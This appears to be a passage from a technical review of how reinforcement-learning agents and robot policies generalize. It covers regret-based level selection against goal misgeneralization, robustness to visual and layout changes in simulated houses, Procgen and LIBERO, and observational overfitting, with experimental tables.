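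Choosing the levels with the highest regret should work better than choosing those with the lowest return, because some levels are impossible. A maze with the cheese walled off gives a return of 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent can't learn anything from it. Its regret is also 0, so the adversary doesn't choose it.

Training then aims at the policy whose highest regret is as low as possible, an objective called minimax expected regret. The second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of this objective's optimum is also within ε of the best return after training, whatever mix of the available levels it meets. The argument has three steps:

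1. Some policy has zero regret everywhere, because a policy that can see which level it is in can act optimally in each one.
2. A policy within ε of the optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε, even on the mix of levels that is worst for it.
3. The mix it meets after training can't be worse than that.

The proxy policy from the example had an average return of 0.99 in training. But an adversary could give it only distinguishing levels, where its regret is 1, and it would then be far from optimal.

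### How well the remedy works

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Domain randomization, the ordinary method, draws training levels at random from a fixed mix.

| Grid world | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by domain randomization |
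|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents scored well on the proxy goal in the test levels, so they were not just incompetent. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

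The researchers compared domain randomization with two methods that choose levels by regret. Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps the levels with the highest estimates for further training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the kept levels to produce similar ones.

The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels to prevent the failure. With the cheese in the corner, all of them prevented it when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some needed even fewer. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, calculated from the best possible return for each level. It prevented the failure in all three grid worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed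 edits that could, ACCEL sometimes prevented the failure even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels.

Outside simple grid worlds, the best possible return is usually impossible to compute, so the practical version of the method replaces it with the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level. Suppose the best possible return is 3 and the agent now gets 1, its highest so far. Its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0, so the adversary discards a level that the agent still needs to train on. This seems to have happened with keys and chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. There are so few chests that an agent is unlikely to do well on a distinguishing level by chance.

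*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) examined the same weakness in mazes that sometimes contain a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, and in only a small share must it fetch the key. PLR with either of two common regret estimates did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. One estimate requires at least one very successful run, which is unlikely on a hard level. The other gives high scores to levels where the agent did better than expected, but on hard levels the agent tends to do worse than expected.

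Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, measures how far the outcome of a run fell short of the best outcome the agent's value function predicted during that run. PLR did much better with this estimate. Another method, which generates each maze bit by bit as the agent explores it, did better still but took about four times as long to train.

Mead and colleagues did not test for goal misgeneralization, and one feature of their estimate could keep training from correcting it. To avoid impossible levels, the estimate gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. If an agent always heads for the corner and never reaches the cheese by chance, the levels that could correct it would be treated as impossible and drop out of training.

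### What the guarantee takes for granted

The second theorem covers only levels that the adversary can choose, so it gives no guarantee for changes outside that range. Someone must have built a simulator or level generator that can place the cheese outside the corner, even if they never suspected that the corner would become a proxy. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see everything about the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend it to agents with a partial view, but the guarantee is weaker because such an agent may have some regret that no policy could avoid.

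The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels. This is easy in a maze, because the program stores the cheese's position. In more realistic tasks, the distinguishing levels are often unusual situations that the designer did not consider when writing the reward function. If the reward is wrong there, training on those levels more often will teach the agent the error.

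## Which changes of appearance make an agent lose an object it knows?

When an agent trained to find yellow lines has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, neither choice is clearly wrong. But if an agent's goal is a bed and a different bed replaces it in the same place, the agent should go to the new bed. Srivastava and colleagues, whose repainted houses came up earlier, tested this change and several others one at a time so they could trace a failure to its cause.

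### One house, several appearances

The agent must find a bed in three of the five simulated houses, a fridge in one and a television in one. It sees a colour image from its own viewpoint and can move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 30 degrees, or tilt its camera. It succeeds once the object is in view and within 1.5 metres, and fails if this takes more than 200 steps. It earns a reward of 10 for success and 1 for each metre it cuts from its straight-line distance to the object, and loses 0.01 for each step.

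Srivastava and colleagues compared eight types of agent. They trained each type five times in each house, with different random seeds, which makes 200 agents. Each agent trained for 300,000 steps and saw only one house. The zero-shot tests began from 25 starting poses, at floor positions held out from training. The test houses kept the same layout and object positions but changed one or more visual factors. These are the average success rates when a single factor changed:

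| What changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 |
| Clutter (two to eight small objects added) | 0.94 |
| Lighting | 0.92 |
| Other objects replaced | 0.90 |
| Sky | 0.89 |
| Goal object replaced | 0.86 |
| Materials of walls, floors and ceilings | 0.66 |

Each replacement object was the same type as the original. One house had no suitable replacement for its goal, so the goal-object figure covers four houses. The averages also leave out five DreamerV3 runs that never learned the training house.

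New surface materials lowered success by far the most, but the drop varied widely between houses. Average success fell from 0.96 to 0.87 in the house with the fridge and from 0.90 to 0.32 in one of the houses with a bed. Each house had only one set of new materials, so it is unclear whether the house or the choice of materials explains the difference.

### A different bed

Changing only the goal object hurt one type of agent much more than average. The success of PPO with an encoder trained from scratch fell from 0.94 to 0.58, about the same as with new surfaces (0.59). Replacing all the other objects instead lowered its success only to 0.86.

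PPO had apparently learned to recognize one particular fridge, and fell from 0.94 to 0.33 when that fridge was replaced. The new object sometimes had a slightly different shape, which moved its nearest surface by up to 0.49 metres. This shift doesn't explain the failure, because it was largest in the house with the fridge, where TD-MPC2 stayed at 0.99. The replacement changed both the shape and the texture, so the experiment doesn't show which of them PPO had relied on.

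The effect also appeared in houses where the surfaces, lighting, sky and other objects had all changed. PPO succeeded 37% of the time in these houses if the original goal object was there, and 17% if it was not.

Agents that succeeded with the new goal object may not have recognized it. The goal never moved during training or testing, and the agent doesn't have to signal that it has found it. An agent that remembers where the fridge is can succeed by going there and facing the right way, whatever the fridge looks like. TD-MPC2's score of 0.99 is equally consistent with remembering the location and recognizing the fridge.

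Agents may also fail when surfaces change partly because they rely on memorized locations. In a house that never changes, an agent can use a patterned floor or a coloured wall as a landmark. Without its landmarks, it may fail because it can no longer locate itself, even if it would still recognize the bed. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have partly memorized the goal's location and used surfaces to work out their own. They did not test moving the goal within an otherwise unchanged house, which would help separate recognizing the goal from remembering where it is.

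### Why the size of the change is a poor guide

One might expect larger changes to the image to do more harm. To check, the researchers pooled the pixels from the 25 starting views and measured how far the distribution of colour values had moved. For each colour channel, this amounts to sorting the n pixel values from both houses and averaging the differences:

W = (1/n) Σ |x_(i) − y_(i)|

Here x_(i) and y_(i) are the i-th smallest pixel values in the original and the changed house, on a scale from 0 to 255. The measure ignores where the pixels are. If two pixels with values of 50 and 200 swap values, W is 0, although each pixel has changed by 150.

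Replacing the goal object shifted the distribution by about one gray level, because the object fills a small part of most views. New lighting shifted it by about five and left PPO's success almost unchanged. In one of the houses with a bed, new surfaces shifted the three colour channels by 58 to 81 gray levels and lowered PPO's success by 14 percentage points, while a new bed lowered it by 41.

Across all the changes, the colour shift had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the average loss of success, mostly because new surfaces both shift the colours a lot and reduce success the most. The correlation was 0.37 among changes that left the surfaces alone and 0.11 among those that included new surfaces. In two of the houses, new surfaces shifted the colours by almost the same amount (8.3 and 8.5 grey levels), but average success fell to 0.87 in one and 0.63 in the other.

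Comparing the images pixel by pixel worked better, with a correlation of 0.86, because it partly reflects where the image changed. But neither measure reflects whether the changed pixels belong to something the agent uses, and a few hundred pixels matter a great deal if the agent can recognize the goal only by them.

The kind of colour change matters too. The new sky and the new lighting moved the distribution by similar amounts, but PPO's success fell to 0.75 under the new sky. The new lighting mainly made the rooms brighter or darker, while the new sky changed the colour balance of the incoming light. In the house with the fridge, the new sky moved the red channel by 17.5 gray levels and the blue by only 2.9.

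### Why separate effects don't add up

Testing one factor at a time helps find a cause, but it doesn't predict what happens when several factors change at once. For PPO, the separate effects of new surfaces, lighting, sky, objects and clutter add up to a loss of 0.94, which would leave it with no successes. When all of these changed together, PPO lost 0.64.

The likely reason is that the failures overlap. If changing the sky stops an agent from reaching the bed from a certain starting pose, and changing the walls does too, the sum counts that pose twice even though the agent can fail there only once.

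TD-MPC2 showed the opposite pattern. Its losses from the separate changes add up to 0.34, but it lost 0.45 when everything changed at once. This could happen if an agent has two cues for the same thing, such as the floor pattern and a familiar sofa, and can manage with either one but fails when it loses both. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than for PPO's overlap, because TD-MPC2's success under the full change varied considerably between seeds.

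### Which agents coped best

The eight types differed in how they obtained their features and how they used them:

- Two PPO agents trained their own encoders from scratch. One of them also trained with augmentation, which here means random changes to the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of its images.
- Three PPO agents used frozen encoders that others had already trained on large collections of ordinary images. MAE had learned to fill in the missing pixels of partly hidden images, I-JEPA to predict the features of the hidden parts, and DINOv2 to produce features that are useful for many visual tasks.
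- DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned world models with their own encoders. DreamerV3 reconstructs its observations, while TD-MPC2 predicts future features, rewards and values without reconstructing anything.
- The last type was TD-MPC2 on frozen DINOv2 features.

| Agent | Training house | New goal object | New surfaces | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| PPO with augmentation | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
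| PPO on I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| PPO on MAE | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| PPO on DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| TD-MPC2 on DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

For DreamerV3, the first and last columns include the five runs that failed to learn, but the middle two leave them out, so the two pairs of columns are not directly comparable. The runs that did learn averaged 0.91 in the training house.

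TD-MPC2 on DINOv2 was the most robust. Its success rate was still 0.96 when clutter, lighting, sky and objects all changed, and fell to 0.83 when the surfaces changed as well. In the hardest house, however, it was only 0.50.

Augmentation made PPO more robust to the new sky, which is a change of colour, but not to new surfaces, which also change the texture. Its benefit also shrank with training. When everything except clutter was changed, the augmented agent succeeded 47% of the time after 150,000 steps, against 27% for ordinary PPO. After 300,000 steps the figures were 35% and 29%, even though the augmented agent had improved in its original house.

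Other kinds of augmentation may do better. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images of simulated control tasks, then tested them without further training under seven types of visual change. On the DMC tasks, SVEA and SRM, two model-free methods that heavily alter their training images, scored 726 and 752. DrQ-v2, which only shifts its training images slightly, scored 626.

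### What the comparison can't isolate

DreamerV3 ended up ahead of TD-MPC2 when everything changed. Park and colleagues found the same order, with DreamerV3 scoring 635 against 599 on the DMC tasks and 64 against 40 on a set of robot-arm tasks. These results don't show that reconstruction explains DreamerV3's lead, because the two agents also differ in many other ways, including how they remember earlier images and choose actions. In the houses, the difference in how much of their original success they retained was also not statistically significant.

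Only two pairs of agents in the house study differ in a single respect: PPO with and without augmentation, and PPO on I-JEPA and on MAE, which have the same architecture but were pretrained on different tasks. When everything except clutter changed, the I-JEPA agent retained 14 percentage points more of its original success than the MAE agent, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

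DINOv2's advantage over both could have several causes, including its larger network and larger number of training images. PPO and TD-MPC2 received the same DINOv2 features but use different learning algorithms and train different numbers of weights. The two versions of TD-MPC2 differ in encoder, image resolution and number of input frames (three successive frames versus one). The study therefore shows that some complete agents are more robust than others, but not which component is responsible for the difference.

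In altered houses, TD-MPC2 with its own encoder retained significantly more of its success than PPO, which has no world model. This counts against Park and colleagues' argument that model-based agents are especially vulnerable to visual changes. If an unfamiliar background distorts the features, a world model bases its first prediction on them and each later prediction on the one before, so the error can grow at each step. TD-MPC2 planned only three steps ahead, which may have limited this growth.

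### Do frozen pretrained encoders help?

DINOv2 features helped both PPO and TD-MPC2 in the houses, but an earlier study had found no such benefit for model-based agents. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) gave DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 a range of frozen encoders, including DINOv2, and tested them on ten tasks. These agents learned no faster than agents that trained their own encoders, and on average they did worse with unfamiliar colours, sizes and objects.

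Schneider and colleagues suspected that the frozen features made rewards harder to predict. In a pendulum task, they compared each encoder's prediction errors with its agent's overall performance. Agents with larger errors in predicting rewards tended to perform worse (r = −0.66), while errors in predicting the next state were only weakly correlated with performance (r = −0.22). A general-purpose encoder isn't trained to emphasize the details that determine reward in a particular task, and a frozen one can't be updated to do so.

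Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) obtained both results with the same algorithm, DreamerV3, in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up objects from a table. When the objects and their positions were new, agents with pretrained encoders did worse than the agent trained from scratch, as in the earlier study. But when the table also had a darker wood texture, the agent trained from scratch lost 106% of its performance, while the best pretrained agent lost 28%. The agent trained from scratch did worse than random play and tended to turn its camera away from the table.

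Their driving task gave a similar result. The agent trained from scratch on a mostly sunny road lost 79% of its performance in moderately bad weather and 87% in severe weather or darkness. The agent with frozen DINOv2 features lost 6% and 33%. Jones and colleagues used only three seeds for each agent, but these differences are large.

The two kinds of test differ in whether the feature that changed had also varied during training. On the table task, objects and positions varied throughout training, so an encoder trained from scratch could learn to handle new ones, but the table's texture never varied. Schneider and colleagues likewise trained on 80% of the possible variations and tested on the remaining 20%, whereas nothing in the house study varied during training. A pretrained encoder seems to help mainly when the feature that changes never varied during the agent's own training.

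Srivastava and colleagues list this as one of three possible reasons why their results differ from the earlier ones, without testing any of them. The second is that their indoor scenes look different from the earlier tasks. But the table task used a newer version of one of the earlier simulators, and pretrained encoders helped there once the texture changed. The third is that the earlier agents may have suffered because the frozen features passed through only a single linear layer. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because Schneider and colleagues found a negligible difference when they tried several layers with one of their encoders, and the later DreamerV3 agents benefited from pretrained features with a linear layer.

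Jones and colleagues found that the agent usually did better under the hardest changes when training adjusted the last quarter of the encoder's layers than when the encoder was fully frozen. When training adjusted every layer, the agent failed on the new table texture much as the agent trained from scratch did. The fully adjusted encoders had also become very poor at classifying ordinary photographs, a sign that they had lost much of what they had learned in pretraining.

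Even with a good frozen encoder, an agent can still depend somewhat on appearance. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) tested DINO-WM, a planner that predicts how frozen DINOv2 features will change after each action. DINO-WM reached the goal in a simple maze 80% of the time, but changing only the background reduced this rate by 10–40% in relative terms, to 48% at worst. The direction in which the features varied most mainly reflected the maze's background and layout, so the planner still received a lot of information about the background, which may explain the drop. Adding an encoder trained with a bisimulation objective, which teaches it to ignore differences that don't affect what happens next, prevented almost all of the drop.

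## What breaks when walls or objects are rearranged?

If the walls or furniture in a house are rearranged, an agent may need a new route, and it will then fail if it memorized the old one. Repainting the house doesn't cause this problem, because the agent can still follow the route it learned. Researchers usually test how well an agent handles new layouts by training it on some levels of a game and testing it on new levels from the same generator.

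### How many levels does an agent need?

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed CoinRun for this purpose. They trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and then tested them zero-shot on new levels. They ran the same test with random mazes up to 25 cells wide, in which the agent sees only the 9×9 patch of cells around it. These are the percentages of levels that the agents solved:

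| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

The agents trained on 100 levels solved almost all of them but failed on a third of the new ones. They needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap between training and new levels below two percentage points in CoinRun, and far more in the mazes. The mazes are closer to a pure test of layout, because they contain only walls, empty cells, the goal and the agent. But they also require the agent to remember where it has been, which may partly explain why they took more levels.

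The CoinRun test didn't measure whether agents would go to a coin that had moved, because the coin was at the far right in the new levels too. Langosco and colleagues later found that an agent could solve nearly all of those levels and still ignore a moved coin.

The figures above come from a fairly deep network. A simpler one did just as well on new CoinRun levels (66.8%) after training on 100 levels, but it was almost ten points behind after training on 500. A better network apparently helps only if the training levels are varied enough. With 500 levels, several standard ways of discouraging memorization narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. Making the agent take occasional random actions during training helped more than any of them. Combining three of the standard methods was only slightly better than using one.

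In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the test to the 16 Procgen games. They trained each agent for 200 million steps on a set of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

In many of the games, adding levels beyond a certain number also raised the score on the training levels. This is unusual, because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to teach the skills that harder levels require.

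They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much like an ordinary Atari game. Each episode began on the first level, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels. But testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

### What does a score on new levels mean?

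A score on new levels is hard to interpret without knowing how well an agent could do by chance. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) therefore measured how well random play scored on the same levels as the trained agents. The study covered eight Procgen games, with 200 training levels and 100 new ones. Most of the PPO agents trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual amount for easy levels.

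The result also depends on how the agent chooses its actions in the test. A PPO policy gives each action a probability. The tester can draw actions according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, or always take the most probable action, which is called greedy selection. These are scores on new levels in four of the games:

| Game | Random play | Trained agent, sampled | Trained agent, greedy |
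|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same network did either five times as well as random play or worse, depending on how it chose its actions. A greedy agent may get stuck repeating a move that fails, whereas a random player eventually wanders off and may reach the goal. Keshari considers this plausible but did not test it directly. Greedy agents may also do badly because several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing in a given game, which splits a good move's probability and can lead the agent to choose a worse move. But Miner and Heist agents still did worse than random play after Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions.

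The clearest evidence that agents memorize levels comes from Heist, a game in which the player collects keys to open locks. When Keshari extended training to 25 million steps, the agents' score on the 200 training levels rose to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but their score on new levels did not improve.

Keshari also examined the published code of 12 earlier Procgen projects. All 11 that tested on new levels sampled actions from their PPO-type agents' policies, and nine of these had no explicit setting for sampling in their test code. Published generalization gaps are therefore mostly those of the sampled policy, even where nobody deliberately chose sampling.

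New levels were still difficult in 2026. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a descendant of DQN that combines several networks to make its value estimates more reliable. After 25 million steps on 200 easy levels per game, it averaged 0.40 on new levels, against 0.33 for PPO. Scores are scaled so that 1 is close to the best possible and 0 is roughly what an agent achieves if it trains without seeing the screen. In CoinRun, such an agent can still beat random play, which scores −0.34, presumably by running right and jumping. A higher score on new levels doesn't by itself show that the gap between training and new levels has narrowed, because the agent may also have improved on its training levels.

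Agents can overfit to their training levels even when they learn without rewards. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes policies trained to imitate an expert's actions in the Procgen games Maze and Heist, using 20 demonstrations for each of 200 levels. A policy that copied a fully informed expert came close to the maximum score on those levels, but its score on new levels fell slightly as training went on. A policy that copied a "blindfolded" expert, who lacked some information about the task, did about as well on the training levels and kept improving on new ones. Generalization therefore depends on what the demonstrations contain as well as how many levels they cover.

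### Moving a room without changing it

Procgen changes the artwork, the enemies and the layout together, so its gap can't show how much harm the layout does. Mesbah and Wu separated a change of location from a change of layout in FourRooms, a grid world with rooms 13 cells wide. They trained two model-based agents, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC (the predecessor of TD-MPC2), in one room for 100,000 steps. They then froze the agents' world models and measured how well the models predicted the result of a single action in other rooms:

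G = log₁₀(E_test / E_train)

E_test is the prediction error in the test room, and E_train is the average error in the training room. A value of 0 means the error is no larger than in training, and a value of 1 means it is ten times as large.

Each agent received one of three kinds of input. The first was its global coordinates and the direction it was facing. The second was its direction and the distances to the nearest obstacle in front, behind, left and right. The third combined the two.

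In the translation test, Mesbah and Wu moved the whole training room by 26 or 39 cells without changing its layout. The prediction error grew considerably when the agent received global coordinates, but much less when it received distances. In the main test across the four rooms, the combined input gave a result between those of the other two inputs.

Suppose the agent is facing a wall at x = 5, with three free cells between it and the wall. A step forward takes it to x = 6. After the whole room moves by 26 cells, the same step takes it from x = 31 to x = 32. The rule is still "add 1", but the network was trained on only a narrow range of coordinates and may have learned a rule that works only there. It may also have learned that steps fail at a certain value of x, where the wall used to be. Distances don't change when everything moves together, and neither do the positions measured from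 the player in the Atari experiments, so a network given these inputs can make the same prediction as before.

The combined input contains everything in the distance input, yet the network trained on it generalized less well. This is probably because the coordinates were as reliable as the distances during training, so the network did not learn to ignore them.

In the layout test, the obstacles moved but the room did not. If the model receives only coordinates, its errors near the new obstacles are harder to attribute to the model itself, because its input doesn't include where those obstacles are. Distances do provide this information, which may be why they are more useful here than player-relative positions were in the altered Ms. Pac-Man maze, where the agent did badly despite having those positions.

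Mesbah and Wu chose the distance input because it barely changes when a room moves, and they call it an optimistic reference. An agent that learns from images has to work out these distances itself. Their study also measured prediction error, not whether the agents reached a goal. A model can be wrong about cells the agent never needs to visit, or right almost everywhere but wrong about the one doorway the agent must use. An agent given only distances also couldn't tell two identical rooms apart, which matters if only one contains the goal.

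The features that TD-MPC learned were not reliably independent of location either. Mesbah and Wu fitted a linear readout of the agent's direction in the training room, and it did not always work in other rooms, even though every kind of input represents direction the same way in every room. The encoder had apparently mixed direction with information about the agent's location.

### Robot arms that reach for the old position

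Many recent robot policies start from large models pretrained on images, text and the movements of many robots. Tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, suggest that even after this pretraining, policies often depend on the exact position of an object.

In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) tested two robot policies that had learned by imitation. They used six LIBERO tasks and moved both the target object that the robot should pick up and the objects around it. π0.5, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements, succeeded in 1.7% of trials. Cosmos Policy never succeeded. The robots picked up the wrong object or repeatedly closed the gripper on empty space near the target's old position.

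The robot policies behaved much like the maze agent that went to the corner after the cheese had moved, but they had only learned to copy movements, whereas the maze agent was rewarded for reaching the cheese. If the movements always ended in the same place, a policy could copy them well by going there.

Zhang and colleagues also built a planner that succeeded in 82.0% of trials. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, first finds the object in the camera images and proposes a target for the arm. A world model then predicts what would happen, and the planner adjusts the movement before carrying it out. The planner grasps the object using a small policy trained on five demonstrations of each task, all in the original layout.

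The small policy failed when it had to do the whole task in the new layout, but it worked once the planner had brought the arm close to the object. This suggests that the grasping skill had carried over and that the main problem was finding the right place. Without the world model's predictions, the same planner succeeded in 37.7% of trials. Explicitly locating the object therefore accounts for a large part of the improvement, and checking the movement in advance accounts for the rest.

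### Moving objects by a few centimetres

Reinforcement learning lets a robot practise and find out whether it has succeeded, which copying demonstrations alone does not. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) first trained π0.5 to copy a single demonstration of a task, then froze it and trained a small additional network by reinforcement learning. This network receives the frozen model's features and proposed movement, and outputs a corrected movement. On ten LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 33.5% to 91.2%.

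On three of these tasks, Kowshik and colleagues then moved the objects by a random distance of up to 5, 10 or 20 centimetres and also turned them slightly, by up to 14 degrees in the hardest test. These are the average success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Usual positions | Up to 5 cm | Up to 10 cm | Up to 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 1 demonstration | 13.3 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, refined by reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 63.6 | 35.6 | 14.2 |
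| Imitation, 50 demonstrations | – | 79.3 | 63.3 | 24.7 |

Reinforcement learning improved on the initial imitation policy at every distance, but both policies' success rates fell by about the same proportion as distance increased. Each policy kept about three quarters of its original success at 5 centimetres and about a sixth at 20. Training seems to have made the demonstrated behaviour much more reliable but not much less dependent on position. The comparison is rough because the imitation policy rarely succeeded to begin with.

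Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. When the objects were moved by up to 10 centimetres, the refined policy still put a bowl in a drawer 70.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the policy with 50 demonstrations. But it put two items of food in a basket only 14.0% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the other policy.

To find out why 50 demonstrations usually helped more, the researchers collected 50 successful runs of the refined policy and trained π0.5 to copy them. The resulting policy performed worse than the refined policy when objects were moved. The human demonstrations covered a wider range of situations than the robot's successful runs, so the number of examples alone does not explain why the demonstrations helped.

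Larger rearrangements reduced success further. Kowshik and colleagues swapped the positions of two objects in five tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered LIBERO tasks. The refined policy's average success fell from 88.7% to zero, and the policy it started from also fell to zero. When only the objects' appearance changed in the same five tasks, the refined policy still succeeded 82.0% of the time. Rewording the instructions across all ten tasks made almost no difference. The pretrained features seem to have protected the policy against changes in appearance and wording, but not against a change in where it had to move.

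The failures of imitation and reinforcement learning show that a learner can come to depend on particular positions with or without a reward, though the causes may differ. The refined policy is weak evidence about reinforcement learning by itself, because it gets its features and proposed movements from a policy trained by imitation and may have inherited some of that policy's dependence on position. The CoinRun and Procgen agents learned from reward alone, so they are better evidence.

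Zhang and colleagues saw their robots reach for the old positions after the swap. A robot could also fail by going to the right object but approaching it from a bad angle.

### Practising with wider displacements

If the problem is a narrow range of experience, widening that range should help. Kowshik and colleagues continued training the refined policy with the objects displaced by up to 5 centimetres, then 10, then 20. They increased the distance only after the policy's success rate exceeded 60%, and they gave it no further demonstrations.

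They tried this on the two tasks where performance had dropped most. Average success rose from 51.0% to 69.3% at 5 centimetres and from 18.3% to 52.0% at 10 centimetres. Most of the gain at 10 centimetres came from the task of putting two moka pots on a stove, where success rose from 22.7% to 75.3%, about the same as with 50 demonstrations. In the food task, success reached only 28.7%, well below the level needed to move on to 20 centimetres.

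After this practice, the policy that solved the moka-pot task has trained on displacements of 10 centimetres. The method can therefore remove a known weakness if the task can be broken into small enough steps. It doesn't show that the policy will work after other rearrangements. The extra training may also have helped regardless of where the objects were.

### Adding more objects

A scene can also change when objects are added. In *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026) tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning to place one cube. With three cubes, it never completed the task, even when a script chose which cube to place next. The other cubes got in the way, and the policy had never learned to avoid them or to release one cube on top of another.

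Their solution keeps this policy frozen and trains two more around it. One chooses the next cube. The other looks at the surroundings of that cube and adjusts each number z that enters or leaves the frozen policy:

z′ = m·z + o

With m = 1 and o = 0, nothing changes. The second policy can, for example, add 3 centimetres to the height of the goal so that the frozen policy carries a cube high enough to clear a stack.

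The second policy describes every other cube by its position relative to the chosen cube, its goal and the robot. It scores each of these cubes separately and keeps only the lowest value of each score. A neighbour 5 centimetres away therefore produces the same score in a scene with three cubes as in one with thirty, and the input stays the same size. As with distances to walls in FourRooms, the input resembles what the policy saw in training even though the scene as a whole is new.

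Mattes and colleagues trained this system with at most nine cubes, and on one type of robot it generalized to scenes with up to thirty without further training. Under the same training budget, fine-tuning the original policy and training a transformer that takes in every object both failed, even with the numbers of cubes used in training. But the system receives each cube's exact position and goal, so it never has to find the cubes in an image.

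## Why does training on reward tie agents to details of the training setting?

A reward measures how well an agent's actions turned out, but not whether the agent chose them for the right reasons. The Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle earned nearly the same reward as one that followed the ball. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why agents come to depend on such details. More than one may apply to the same failure, but the explanations call for different remedies.

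### Irrelevant features that predict good actions

In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the player runs to the right and earns reward for the distance covered. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of the game and found that saliency maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. A level plays out much the same way each time, so the timer indicates how far the agent has got. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached 5,000, the score at which training stopped.

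When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. Both scores remained far below 5,000, so the scoreboard explains only a small part of the shortfall.

Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting: the agent depends on parts of the observation that have no bearing on how the environment works. To study it separately, they kept the task the same and changed only what the agent saw. In level θ, the observation of a state s is

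o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here f produces features that are the same in every level, g_θ produces features that differ between levels, and h joins the two.

A small example shows why training can leave an agent dependent on both an input that stays the same across levels and one that changes. Suppose the state is a number s, the best action is 2s, and the agent sees a = s and b = c·s, where c depends on the level. Its policy is w₁a + w₂b. In a single training level with c = 1, any weights that add to 2 give perfect actions. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally and stops at w₁ = w₂ = 1. In a new level with c = −1, the agent's action is s − s = 0, whatever the state.

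Song and colleagues proved more generally that, in one-step linear control tasks, gradient descent can't remove the policy's dependence on the irrelevant features, so a generalization gap must remain. In their linear experiments, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant features.

The choice of network also affects how well agents generalize. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks on 100 CoinRun levels. All scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on those levels, but their scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. CoinRun levels also differ in layout, so irrelevant features may not explain the whole drop in scores. The controlled experiments isolate the effect of irrelevant features better, but are less realistic because those features always occupy the same part of the observation.

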